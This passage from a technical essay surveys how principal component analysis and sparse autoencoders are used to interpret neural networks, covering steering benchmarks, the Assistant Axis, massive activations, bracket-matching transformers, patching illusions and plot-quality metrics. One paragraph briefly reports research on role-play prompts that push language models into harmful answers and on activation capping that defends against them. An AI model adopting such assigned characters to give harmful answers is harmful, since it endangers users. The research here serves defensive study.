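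Part of the autoencoders' lead over PCA could come from having more directions to choose from. The largest autoencoders offered about 28 times as many as PCA, so the selection step was more likely to find a good one, either by luck or because the feature was very specific. Giving the autoencoder only 2,304 randomly chosen features would show how much this matters. The advantage is still useful in practice, because someone looking for a concept can search the whole set.

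Sparse autoencoders also scored well above PCA and neurons when a language model described what activates each direction. In the same paper, however, simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several tasks.

### Finding and steering concepts

A direction that detects a concept may not be useful for changing what a model writes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two versions of Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, with 144 training examples per concept. Another language model wrote the half that contained the concept, and the other half were Gemma's ordinary answers. Each method supplied one direction $w$ for the concept. The detection score of an activation $h$ is the product $h\cdot w$, and steering replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha w$ while the model writes, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

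The PCA method uses only the activations from examples that contain the concept, $H^+$. It subtracts their mean $\bar h^+$ and takes the first component:

$$w_{\text{PCA}} = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\ \sum_{h\in H^+}\big(w\cdot(h-\bar h^+)\big)^2$$

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences. It pairs up activations at random, from examples with and without the concept, and scales each difference to length 1:

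$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{h_i-h_j}{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert}$$

The first principal component of these differences is $w_{\text{LAT}}$. Without the scaling, LAT would be almost the same as PCA on all the activations, because the covariance matrix of the difference between two random rows is twice that of a single row. The scaling prevents a few very large differences from dominating.

A third method simply subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. These were the average results:

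| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. For steering, a language model rated how well each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

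PCA can miss a concept when something irrelevant varies more. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures the concept and the second measures something irrelevant, such as how formal the text is. Three texts with the concept have activations (2, −3), (2, 0) and (2, 3), and three without it have (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 3). If PCA is run on only the first three, its first component is formality, because the concept doesn't vary among them. Adding the other three doesn't change this, because formality still accounts for six sevenths of the variance. LAT's scaling raises the concept's share from 14% to about 30%, averaged over all possible pairs, but formality still comes first. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gives (2, 0), which is exactly the concept's direction.

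Consistent with this example, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they ran PCA on all the activations instead of only those with the concept. The main problem therefore seems to be that the concept is rarely what varies most in a text, not that PCA was run on the wrong examples.

LAT, which is based on PCA, detected concepts better than the existing sparse features on average and in three of the four layers, but this depended on how the researchers chose the sparse feature. When they chose it using the labelled examples, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually had a suitable direction, but the automatic labels led to the wrong one or described the right one badly.

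But the better choice did not improve steering, and the existing features remained slightly ahead of both PCA methods. In direct comparisons on individual concepts, PCA won 43% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. A plain instruction in the prompt worked much better than any of these directions.

In their reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because of how it chose and labelled their features. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag it predicted best. They removed rare tags, as well as features with little apparent effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

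On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. In the original benchmark, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, compared with less than 0.2 for sparse features. Prompting still worked better, and its scores were also higher than in the original benchmark, perhaps because forum tags are simpler than the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that models are trained to follow prompts, which makes prompting a hard baseline to match.

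The reply is convincing evidence that some sparse features steer well. It doesn't show that a user can find such a feature for any given concept, because the researchers kept only the best matches. They also didn't select principal components the same way, so it's still unclear whether PCA or sparse autoencoders work better for steering.

### A component that researchers named and tested

AxBench tests PCA with a concept and a set of ordinary texts. PCA can do much better when researchers design the data so that the property of interest varies most. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study the characters that language models can play.

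The researchers had three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a pirate or a ghost. Each role had five versions of the instructions, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest. This gave one vector for some roles and two for others, where answers fully in character were averaged separately from answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI. They then applied PCA to each model's vectors, which numbered between 377 and 463.

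Averaging over so many answers removes most of the differences in wording and subject, so the role is the main thing that still varies. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance between roles. On ordinary conversations, the components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations. PCA on those conversations might not have found the same directions.

Lu and colleagues looked at the roles at each end of PC1 and interpreted the axis as similarity to the helpful Assistant that the models normally play. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The order of the roles along PC1 was similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

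Later components were harder to name. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 seemed to run from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it seemed to run from informal to systematic roles. PC3 differed even more between models, and the paper puts question marks after its names for that component.

The researchers checked the name of PC1 by locating each model's default answers along it. With the most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the default answers were within 0.03 of one end of PC1, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine components. This supports the name, because the default answers were not used to find PC1. PC1 still depends on the list of roles, and might have been different if the list had left out ghosts and bards. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, the first component again separated traits that suit the Assistant,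 such as "calm", from ones that don't, such as "bitter".

To test what the direction does, they steered the models along it. In most experiments, they replaced PC1 with the difference between the average default activation and the average role activation, which they call the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two directions could be up to 45 degrees apart, which is still very close in a space with thousands of dimensions. The paper reports that the difference vector was as effective as PC1, and recommends it for other models because their first component may not have the same meaning.

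Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. This is hard to explain if the axis measures only a formal or poetic writing style. Stronger steering did shift Llama and Gemma to a mystical and theatrical style, so the axis probably affects style as well as identity.

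Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning them a character. The researchers also tried a gentler intervention that acts only when the activation $h$ falls too far from the Assistant end. If $v$ is the axis, with length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted position along it, the new activation is

$$h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0).$$

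For an activation at position 1 with a limit of 3, this adds $2v$ and moves it to 3. An activation at position 4 does not change. The method, applied to several layers at once, reduced harmful answers to these prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

"Similarity to the Assistant" is a better name for the axis than "safety", because the axis doesn't measure harmfulness itself. In Qwen, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's position on the axis and how often it answered a later harmful question. Their experiments support the name "similarity to the Assistant" much more strongly than a list of the roles at each end could.

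### A component with two properties

PCA was less clear in a model that reconstructs the paths of neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. The IceCube detector in Antarctica records the faint flashes they cause in the ice. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied this model, which summarises each event in 256 numbers. A final part of the network, the direction head, uses these numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from.

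They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on these summaries, four times as many as PCA could provide. The autoencoder used about 16 features per event. One feature responded to bright, clean events, in which most of the light came from reliable signals. Another responded to events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector doesn't fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. PCA's tenth component captured similar structure but combined the two properties. A plot of only the first two components would not have shown either.

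A single axis from clean to auxiliary is a reasonable way to describe an event, because the more of its pulses are auxiliary, the fewer are clean. One principal component can represent both ends of this axis because its score can be positive or negative, but a sparse autoencoder needs two features because each can only be zero or positive. For example, if a quantity $s$ runs from −2 to 2, PCA can use $s$ itself, while the autoencoder needs $\max(s, 0)$ and $\max(-s, 0)$. The autoencoder's apparent separation of clean from auxiliary pulses therefore comes partly from not allowing negative values.

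But the two sparse features were not exact opposites, because the first also distinguished bright clean events from dim ones, while no feature on the auxiliary side passed a similar test. The autoencoder therefore revealed a difference that a single axis hides. The first feature was also fairly stable: a similar one appeared each time Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained the autoencoder from a new random start, and it passed their checks in three of four runs. The auxiliary feature passed in only one, so the separation into two distinct features is less certain.

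The direction head hardly used the named features. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56 degrees. Removing the bright-clean feature increased the error by 0.034 degrees, barely more than the 0.024 degrees from removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Setting a different feature to zero, one that was active for most events and had no clear physical meaning, raised the error on bright, clean events by 15 degrees.

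The bright-clean feature did matter to a second head, trained on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error. Whether a sparse feature helps explain this network therefore depends on which output is being explained.

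## Does what a projection keeps account for what the network does?

In the neutrino model, the features with clear names hardly affected the predicted direction. Variance can be a similarly poor guide to what a network uses. Analysts usually keep the components with the most variance and drop the rest, which assumes that a network depends most on whatever varies most in its activations.

### Variance and sensitivity

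The limb measurements show how this assumption can fail. PC1, overall limb length, has a variance of 1.8, and PC2, arms that are long for the legs, has a variance of 0.2. Suppose a network computes the difference between standardised arm length and leg length:

$$y = x_1 - x_2 = \sqrt2\,t_2$$

The output depends only on the PC2 score. For the person with lengths (1.5, 0.5), the output is 1. Keeping only PC1 replaces these lengths with (1, 1), so the output becomes 0, as it would for everyone else. This projection keeps 90% of the variance but discards everything the network uses. Keeping only PC2 gives (0.5, −0.5), which produces the correct output even though this projection keeps only 10% of the variance.

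More generally, suppose the output is a weighted sum of the scores, $y = g_1t_1 + g_2t_2 + \dots$ The scores are uncorrelated, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = g_1^2\lambda_1 + g_2^2\lambda_2 + \dots$$

PCA on the data gives the eigenvalues $\lambda$ but not the weights $g$, which come from the network. In the limb example, PC2 contributes as much as PC1 if its weight is three times as large, since $3^2 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. Removing a component and measuring the damage, as Dey and colleagues did in AlexNet, tests the combined effect of its variance and weight.

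### Classifying photographs with 20% of the variance

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, measured how much of the variance in a network's activations is enough to classify photographs. The network was a ResNet-18, an image network with eight main blocks, and it was 92.5% accurate on a set of small photographs in ten classes. They projected the activations after each block onto the first few principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the scores: one that used each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, one that chose the class with the nearest average, and a support vector machine.

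In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. Throughout the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level held only 20–40% of the variance. The common rule of keeping 90% of the variance would have retained far more components than the classifiers needed.

The leading components were therefore useful in these blocks, and most of the other variance was unnecessary. In earlier blocks, however, the support vector machine kept improving as the researchers added low-variance components, so those components also contained information about the classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier got worse after about 100 components. The amount of variance needed depended on both the classifier and the layer.

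Harley and colleagues trained new classifiers on the reduced activations instead of running the network's own later layers on them. Like a successful linear probe, their result shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The last blocks are also an easy case, because the activations there seem to have collapsed almost entirely onto the ten class averages. A language model predicts one of thousands of possible next words, so it would be surprising if two or three components were enough for it.

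### A few huge activations

In many language models, a few tokens (words or pieces of words) have some enormous activation values, called massive activations. They often occur at the first token of a text, and they attract attention from later tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these values can cause the first principal component to capture up to 99.9% of a layer's variance.

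A few tokens can account for most of the variance because variance depends on squared distances. If one token in 100 has the value 100 on some coordinate and the others have 0, the variance along that coordinate is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$. If all the other coordinates together have a variance of 1, PC1 holds 99% of the total.

Delisle and Tan computed PC1's share of the variance in the middle layers of several models, with and without the first token of each text. They also replaced PC1 scores with averages and measured the model's loss in predicting the next token.

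| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share without first token | Normal loss | Loss with PC1 at its overall average | Loss with PC1 at its average for each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |

Replacing PC1 with its overall average lowers the typical probability Qwen assigns to the right token from about 8% to 0.02%. Removing a random direction changes the loss of these four models by less than 0.01, so PC1 is important to their predictions.

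However, GPT-2 and Llama work almost as well as before when the PC1 score at each position is the same for every text. They need a huge value at the first token, but that value doesn't have to depend on the text. A component can therefore hold 97% of the variance and be essential to the model while carrying almost none of the text-specific information the model needs. A plot of Llama's first component would mainly separate first tokens from all the others.

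Dropping the first token solves this problem in GPT-2 and Llama but not in Qwen, where later tokens have massive activations too. Whether it works also depends on how the text is prepared. Llama normally receives a special marker before the text. When Delisle and Tan left the marker out, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token.

The order of the later components isn't a reliable guide either. Removing PC2 raised GPT-2's loss to 4.22 but left Qwen's practically unchanged.

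### What a high explained variance can hide

A dominant PC1 also makes a simplified description look more accurate than it is. Suppose that an autoencoder rebuilds the activations with some error. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the squared error along PC1, $E_1$, plus the squared error in all other directions, $E_r$. Let $V_1$ and $V_r$ be the variances in the same two parts of the space. The unexplained share of the total variance is then

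$$\frac{E_1+E_r}{V_1+V_r} = w\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w)\,\frac{E_r}{V_r}, \qquad w = \frac{V_1}{V_1+V_r}.$$

Here $w$ is PC1's share of the variance. The total is a weighted average of the two unexplained shares, so when $w$ is large, errors outside PC1 barely affect it.

In Qwen, $w$ is 0.99888. The autoencoder rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly and leaves 33% of the other variance unexplained, so the total is about

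$$(1 - 0.99888) \times 0.33 \approx 0.00037.$$

This is why it can explain 99.96% of the variance overall. An autoencoder that perfectly reconstructed PC1 and nothing else would still explain 99.89%. For GPT-2, the unexplained share is 0.4% of the total variance and 14% of the variance outside PC1.

The effect is smaller for some published autoencoders. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, for example, rescale each activation before processing it, and the two figures differ by only about 3% on the rescaled activations. The effect also varies between layers. In the last layer of the language model Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance.

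Delisle and Tan also compared PCA with sparse autoencoders on the variance outside PC1, allowing each method 64 numbers per token. One version of PCA always used the next 64 components. The other chose the 64 components with the largest scores for each token. These are the shares left unexplained:

| Model | Next 64 components | 64 components chosen for each token | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder trained without PC1 |
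|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% | 20% |

Choosing components for each token helps PCA, but the autoencoders still do much better. They have four times as many directions to choose from, which probably explains part of their lead. The comparison used activations from the training text, though the standard autoencoders did about as well on new text.

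The last column is for autoencoders that received activations without PC1. The researchers added PC1 back afterwards. This helped most in Qwen. On tokens with massive activations, the standard autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 features to rebuild PC1.

### Features that matter only in one training run

Massive activations can also distort ablation results for sparse autoencoders. Suppose an activation is (10, 0), where the first coordinate is PC1. An autoencoder can rebuild it from one feature, (1, 0), with strength 10. It can also rebuild it from two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with strength 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. If training limits only the number of active features, both solutions are acceptable when the limit is at least two.

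Removing the first feature of the pair leaves (5, −3.75), which halves the PC1 value and adds an error in a direction where the original activation was zero. So the feature looks very important, although another training run could have rebuilt the same activation without it.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in several models. They ranked GPT-2's features by how much damage their removal caused. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing PC1 before training raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Penalising the total strength of the features also helped, as one would expect from the example, where the single feature needs a strength of 10 and the pair needs 12.5.

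### A network that matches brackets

A simplified description of a network can also be accurate on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this by simplifying part of a network and comparing its predictions with those of the original.

The researchers trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. In a shorter example, "([]", the next closing bracket has to be ")". One way to find it is to track the depth, the number of brackets still open. After "([]" the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(".

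Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each, and its activations had 32 dimensions. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position. The inner product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much the first position attends to the second. The first layer's head appeared to compute depth, and the second layer's head used it to find the matching bracket.

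Friedman and colleagues applied an SVD to the second head's keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. They then projected all keys and queries onto the first few directions and left the rest of the network unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the full keys and queries but used one-hot attention, which gives all attention to the highest-scoring position.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of original network | Four-dimensional keys and queries | One-hot attention |
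|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Considerable disagreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Considerable disagreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The network handles new patterns almost perfectly. But someone who tested the four-dimensional version only on familiar patterns would conclude that four dimensions explain the head, and would expect the network to struggle with new ones. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres caused a similar problem.

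One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. On deeply nested sequences, the original head often gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over other brackets. If the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of another type get 30% each, the network may predict the wrong type. One-hot attention puts all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, so the simplified network can be right where the original is wrong. The simplified network had matched the original on new patterns, so a simplification that passes one test on unfamiliar inputs can still fail another.

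### What the projection left out

An eight-dimensional version of the network made many of the same mistakes as the original. At shallower depths, both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. But the eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

One of the leading directions separates odd depths from even ones, which is useful because an even number of brackets always lies between a matching pair. The projection kept this coarse distinction but lost some of the finer differences between depths.

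Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. The SVD used only training sequences, so it may have dropped directions that are constant in those sequences and matter only for deeper nesting. Alternatively, some features may vary too little to be among the leading directions, even when the data include every depth. Recomputing the SVD with deeper sequences would help decide between these explanations.

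### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. These had four layers, four attention heads per layer, and 64-dimensional keys and queries, and were trained on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same in cases where the original prediction was correct.

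The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement did not clearly differ between ordinary and deeply nested Java. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, nearby text often helps to predict a bracket, so the network depends less on any single attention head.

The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head mattered especially for repeated names, and seemed to copy text by finding an earlier occurrence and repeating what came next. With its keys and queries reduced to 16 dimensions, agreement on these names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. An average over all characters would mostly hide this failure, since many characters are spaces or parts of common keywords.

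Friedman and colleagues caution that they studied small models on a few tasks and simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could make the differences larger.

Delisle and Tan provide some evidence from larger models by running nine language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on activations rebuilt by sparse autoencoders. The loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24. In Qwen it rose by 0.12, or by 0.06 when the autoencoder left PC1 unchanged. The test text came from Wikipedia, like the training text. The modest increases therefore show that large models can work with simplified activations on familiar text, but not how they would behave on other kinds of text.

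### Changing a direction that the network doesn't use

Researchers often test whether a network uses a direction by activation patching, which means copying activations from one input's run into another's, as Feucht and colleagues did with Llama. To patch only a direction $v$ of length 1, they replace the activation $h$ with

$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the activation from the other input. If the output changes as though the input had changed, it is natural to conclude that the network uses this direction to carry the information.

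Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first unit is not connected to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal use. The third carries the signal.

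Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works perfectly without changing the third unit. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", and it uses which name came first to do this. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired.

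They looked for such a direction in a group of 3,072 units that earlier work had found to be unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they copied | Unimportant units | Residual stream |
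|---|---|---|
| All activations at that location | −8% | 124% |
| Only the learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the unimportant units, copying one direction had a large effect, but copying everything had almost none. Most of the effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, so they accept the direction there as a real representation of name order. They could also find an effective direction in the unimportant units after replacing the weights there with random numbers, which is strong evidence that a successful patch alone can be misleading.

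### The reply

DAS's developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard such directions as discoveries about how the network represents information. They show that the toy network's third unit can fail the test with the disconnected part removed, even though it is the direction that carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the third unit appears to lose 80% of its effect.

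This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. The test can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

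Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units can swap the directions' roles. They argue that such a rotation would be much less natural in GPT-2, where it would have to combine activations from different parts of the model.

Another objection is that patching the direction in the unimportant units rarely changed GPT-2's answer. The model chose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They also point out that a preference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the model initially had only a slight preference.

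GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a patch that reduces this preference by 47%, measured in log odds, lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for a single component, because several components usually contribute to an answer. The low success rate is still a good reason not to claim that this direction encodes name order, but it doesn't explain why copying the whole layer has so little effect.

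Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that changed a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in the larger GPT-2 XL. The reply's criticism of this experiment is stronger. A direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts may simply insert the desired answer, so its success is weak evidence of where the model stores facts in general.

The two groups agree about much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their learned directions in the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, while those in the other units changed it in 4%.

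### Comparing a part with the whole

Later work has looked at whether patched activations resemble those that occur naturally. In the toy network, the first and third units are always equal and the second is always zero, so (3, 2, 1) can occur only through a patch. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders, produce such unnatural activations.

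Unnatural activations are easy to create by accident. If activations lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues argue that an unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore how it differs from natural ones, but not if the difference switches on a normally inactive pathway. They trained directions with an added penalty for unnatural activations. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this penalty reduces the differences overall but doesn't target the harmful ones.

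Choosing directions without reference to the output should also reduce the risk. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments partly on these grounds. It patches subspaces of the residual stream that are chosen to be nearly independent of one another, so combining their values from different inputs is less likely to produce an unnatural activation.

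Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that if perpendicular directions together span the space, the effects of patching them separately add up approximately to the effect of patching everything. In a linear network the sum is exact. For the change from 1 to 5 in the toy network, the effects are:

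- $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4.
- $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4.
- $(0, 0, 1)$ raises it by 4.

The sum is 4, the same as for the whole activation. Patching only the first and third directions would raise the output by 8, twice as much as patching the whole activation, because it leaves out the direction that lowers the output. Patching part of an activation can therefore have a larger effect than patching all of it, even if that part doesn't represent the information more cleanly.

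Training can favour such parts. On one published benchmark, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input, instead of rewarding it for ever larger effects. This removed most of the excess just before the output across fourteen models.

Their comparison also applies to the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted. In the residual stream, the learned direction had an effect of 141%, compared with 124% for the whole activation, so some of its effect may come from how DAS trained it. Separate evidence that the direction is real comes from its cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03.

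## How can a claim that a projection is interpretable be tested?

A claim that a projection is interpretable may concern the picture, the axes or the model, and each needs its own tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sort such tests into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation gives real users their real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) uses the example of doctors who make diagnoses with a system's help, and whose results researchers compare with a reasonable baseline.
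- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task that resembles the real one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal measure that is supposed to stand in for interpretability.

| Claim | Test | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The picture keeps the data's structure | Trustworthiness and continuity | Functionally-grounded |
| People can read the picture | Questions about a plot | Human-grounded |
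| The axes have meanings | Intrusion tests and blind labelling | Human-grounded |
| The axes have meanings | Automated interpretability scores | Functionally-grounded |
| People can follow the model | Predicting its outputs | Human-grounded |
| The explanation helps people in their work | Decisions by real users | Application-grounded |

### Neighbours in the picture

People read a scatter plot largely by noticing which points are close together. Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours in the plot were also neighbours in the original data. Continuity measures whether the original neighbours are still together in the plot. Lespinats and Aupetit (2010), in *Mapping without visualizing local default is nonsense*, give this formula for trustworthiness:

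$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of points and $k$ is the number of nearest neighbours considered. The set $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours of point $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest points in the plot but not in the original data. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest point to $i$ in the original data, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Continuity uses the same formula with the plot and the original data exchanged, so it penalises points that are neighbours in the original data but not in the plot.

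For example, take four of the 101 people from the limb data and plot only their PC1 scores:

| Person | Arm length | Leg length | PC1 score | Nearest person in the data | Nearest person on PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | C | B |
| B | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.34 | D | A |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | A | D |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 | B | C |

With $k = 1$, all four people have a false neighbour. B was originally the second nearest person to A, which adds an error of 1. A was the third nearest to B, which adds 2. C and D add 1 each, for a total of 5. The fraction in front of the sums is 1/8, so trustworthiness is $1 - 5/8 = 0.375$. Continuity is $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$. PC1 does not capture body proportions, so it puts long-armed A next to long-legged B.

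Random neighbours would score 0.5 on average in this example, so PC1 does worse than chance. In *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003) also estimated a score of about 0.5 for random neighbours in their data. They used the score of a random linear projection as a practical lower limit. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a trustworthiness of 0.8 is good.

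Kaski and colleagues argue that trustworthiness matters more than continuity when people explore data, because false neighbours in a plot mislead them, while missing neighbours only hide possible discoveries. But continuity matters just as much to someone who claims that two groups are separate, because a plot can split one group and show a gap that isn't in the data.

An average also does not show where the errors are. Lespinats and Aupetit therefore compute both measures for each point and colour the plot accordingly. In the example, B has a trustworthiness of 0 and the others have 0.5. Lespinats and Aupetit compare reading the coloured plot to reading a world map, which works because everyone knows the map cuts through the Pacific.

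A plot can have perfect trustworthiness and continuity scores and still misplace clusters relative to each other. If someone moved a compact group of 100 points to an empty part of the plot, each point would keep the same ten nearest neighbours, so neither score would change for $k = 10$. Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2021) conclude that the two scores fail to measure how reliably a plot shows the relations between clusters, and propose two other measures for this. High scores also don't explain why a pattern appears. For example, the parabola of a random walk can score well because it keeps most neighbours together.

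Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, deliberately produced bad plots with good scores by training a neural network to place points so that a chosen measure stayed high. In one plot of handwritten digits, trustworthiness rose from 0.76 to 0.91 although the points had collapsed into an unreadable shape. The share of points closer to the centre of their own class than to any other fell from 49% to 27%, so checking this second measure would have revealed the problem. The researchers compared eight measures on such plots and recommend the four that revealed the problem most clearly, including this second one. They acknowledge that such plots are unlikely to arise by accident. PCA is also less prone to this problem because it can't move points individually. A low score is still a good reason to reject a plot.

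### Questions for viewers

A more direct test is to ask people questions that have right answers. Their answers are better evidence than the ratings Icke and Rosenberg collected, because people can like a misleading plot.

In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 44 university students' answers to four-option questions about scatter plots of wine samples. The students got 97% right when they only had to read the plot, but 58% when they had to apply their knowledge of PCA, for example by combining the samples' positions with the loadings.

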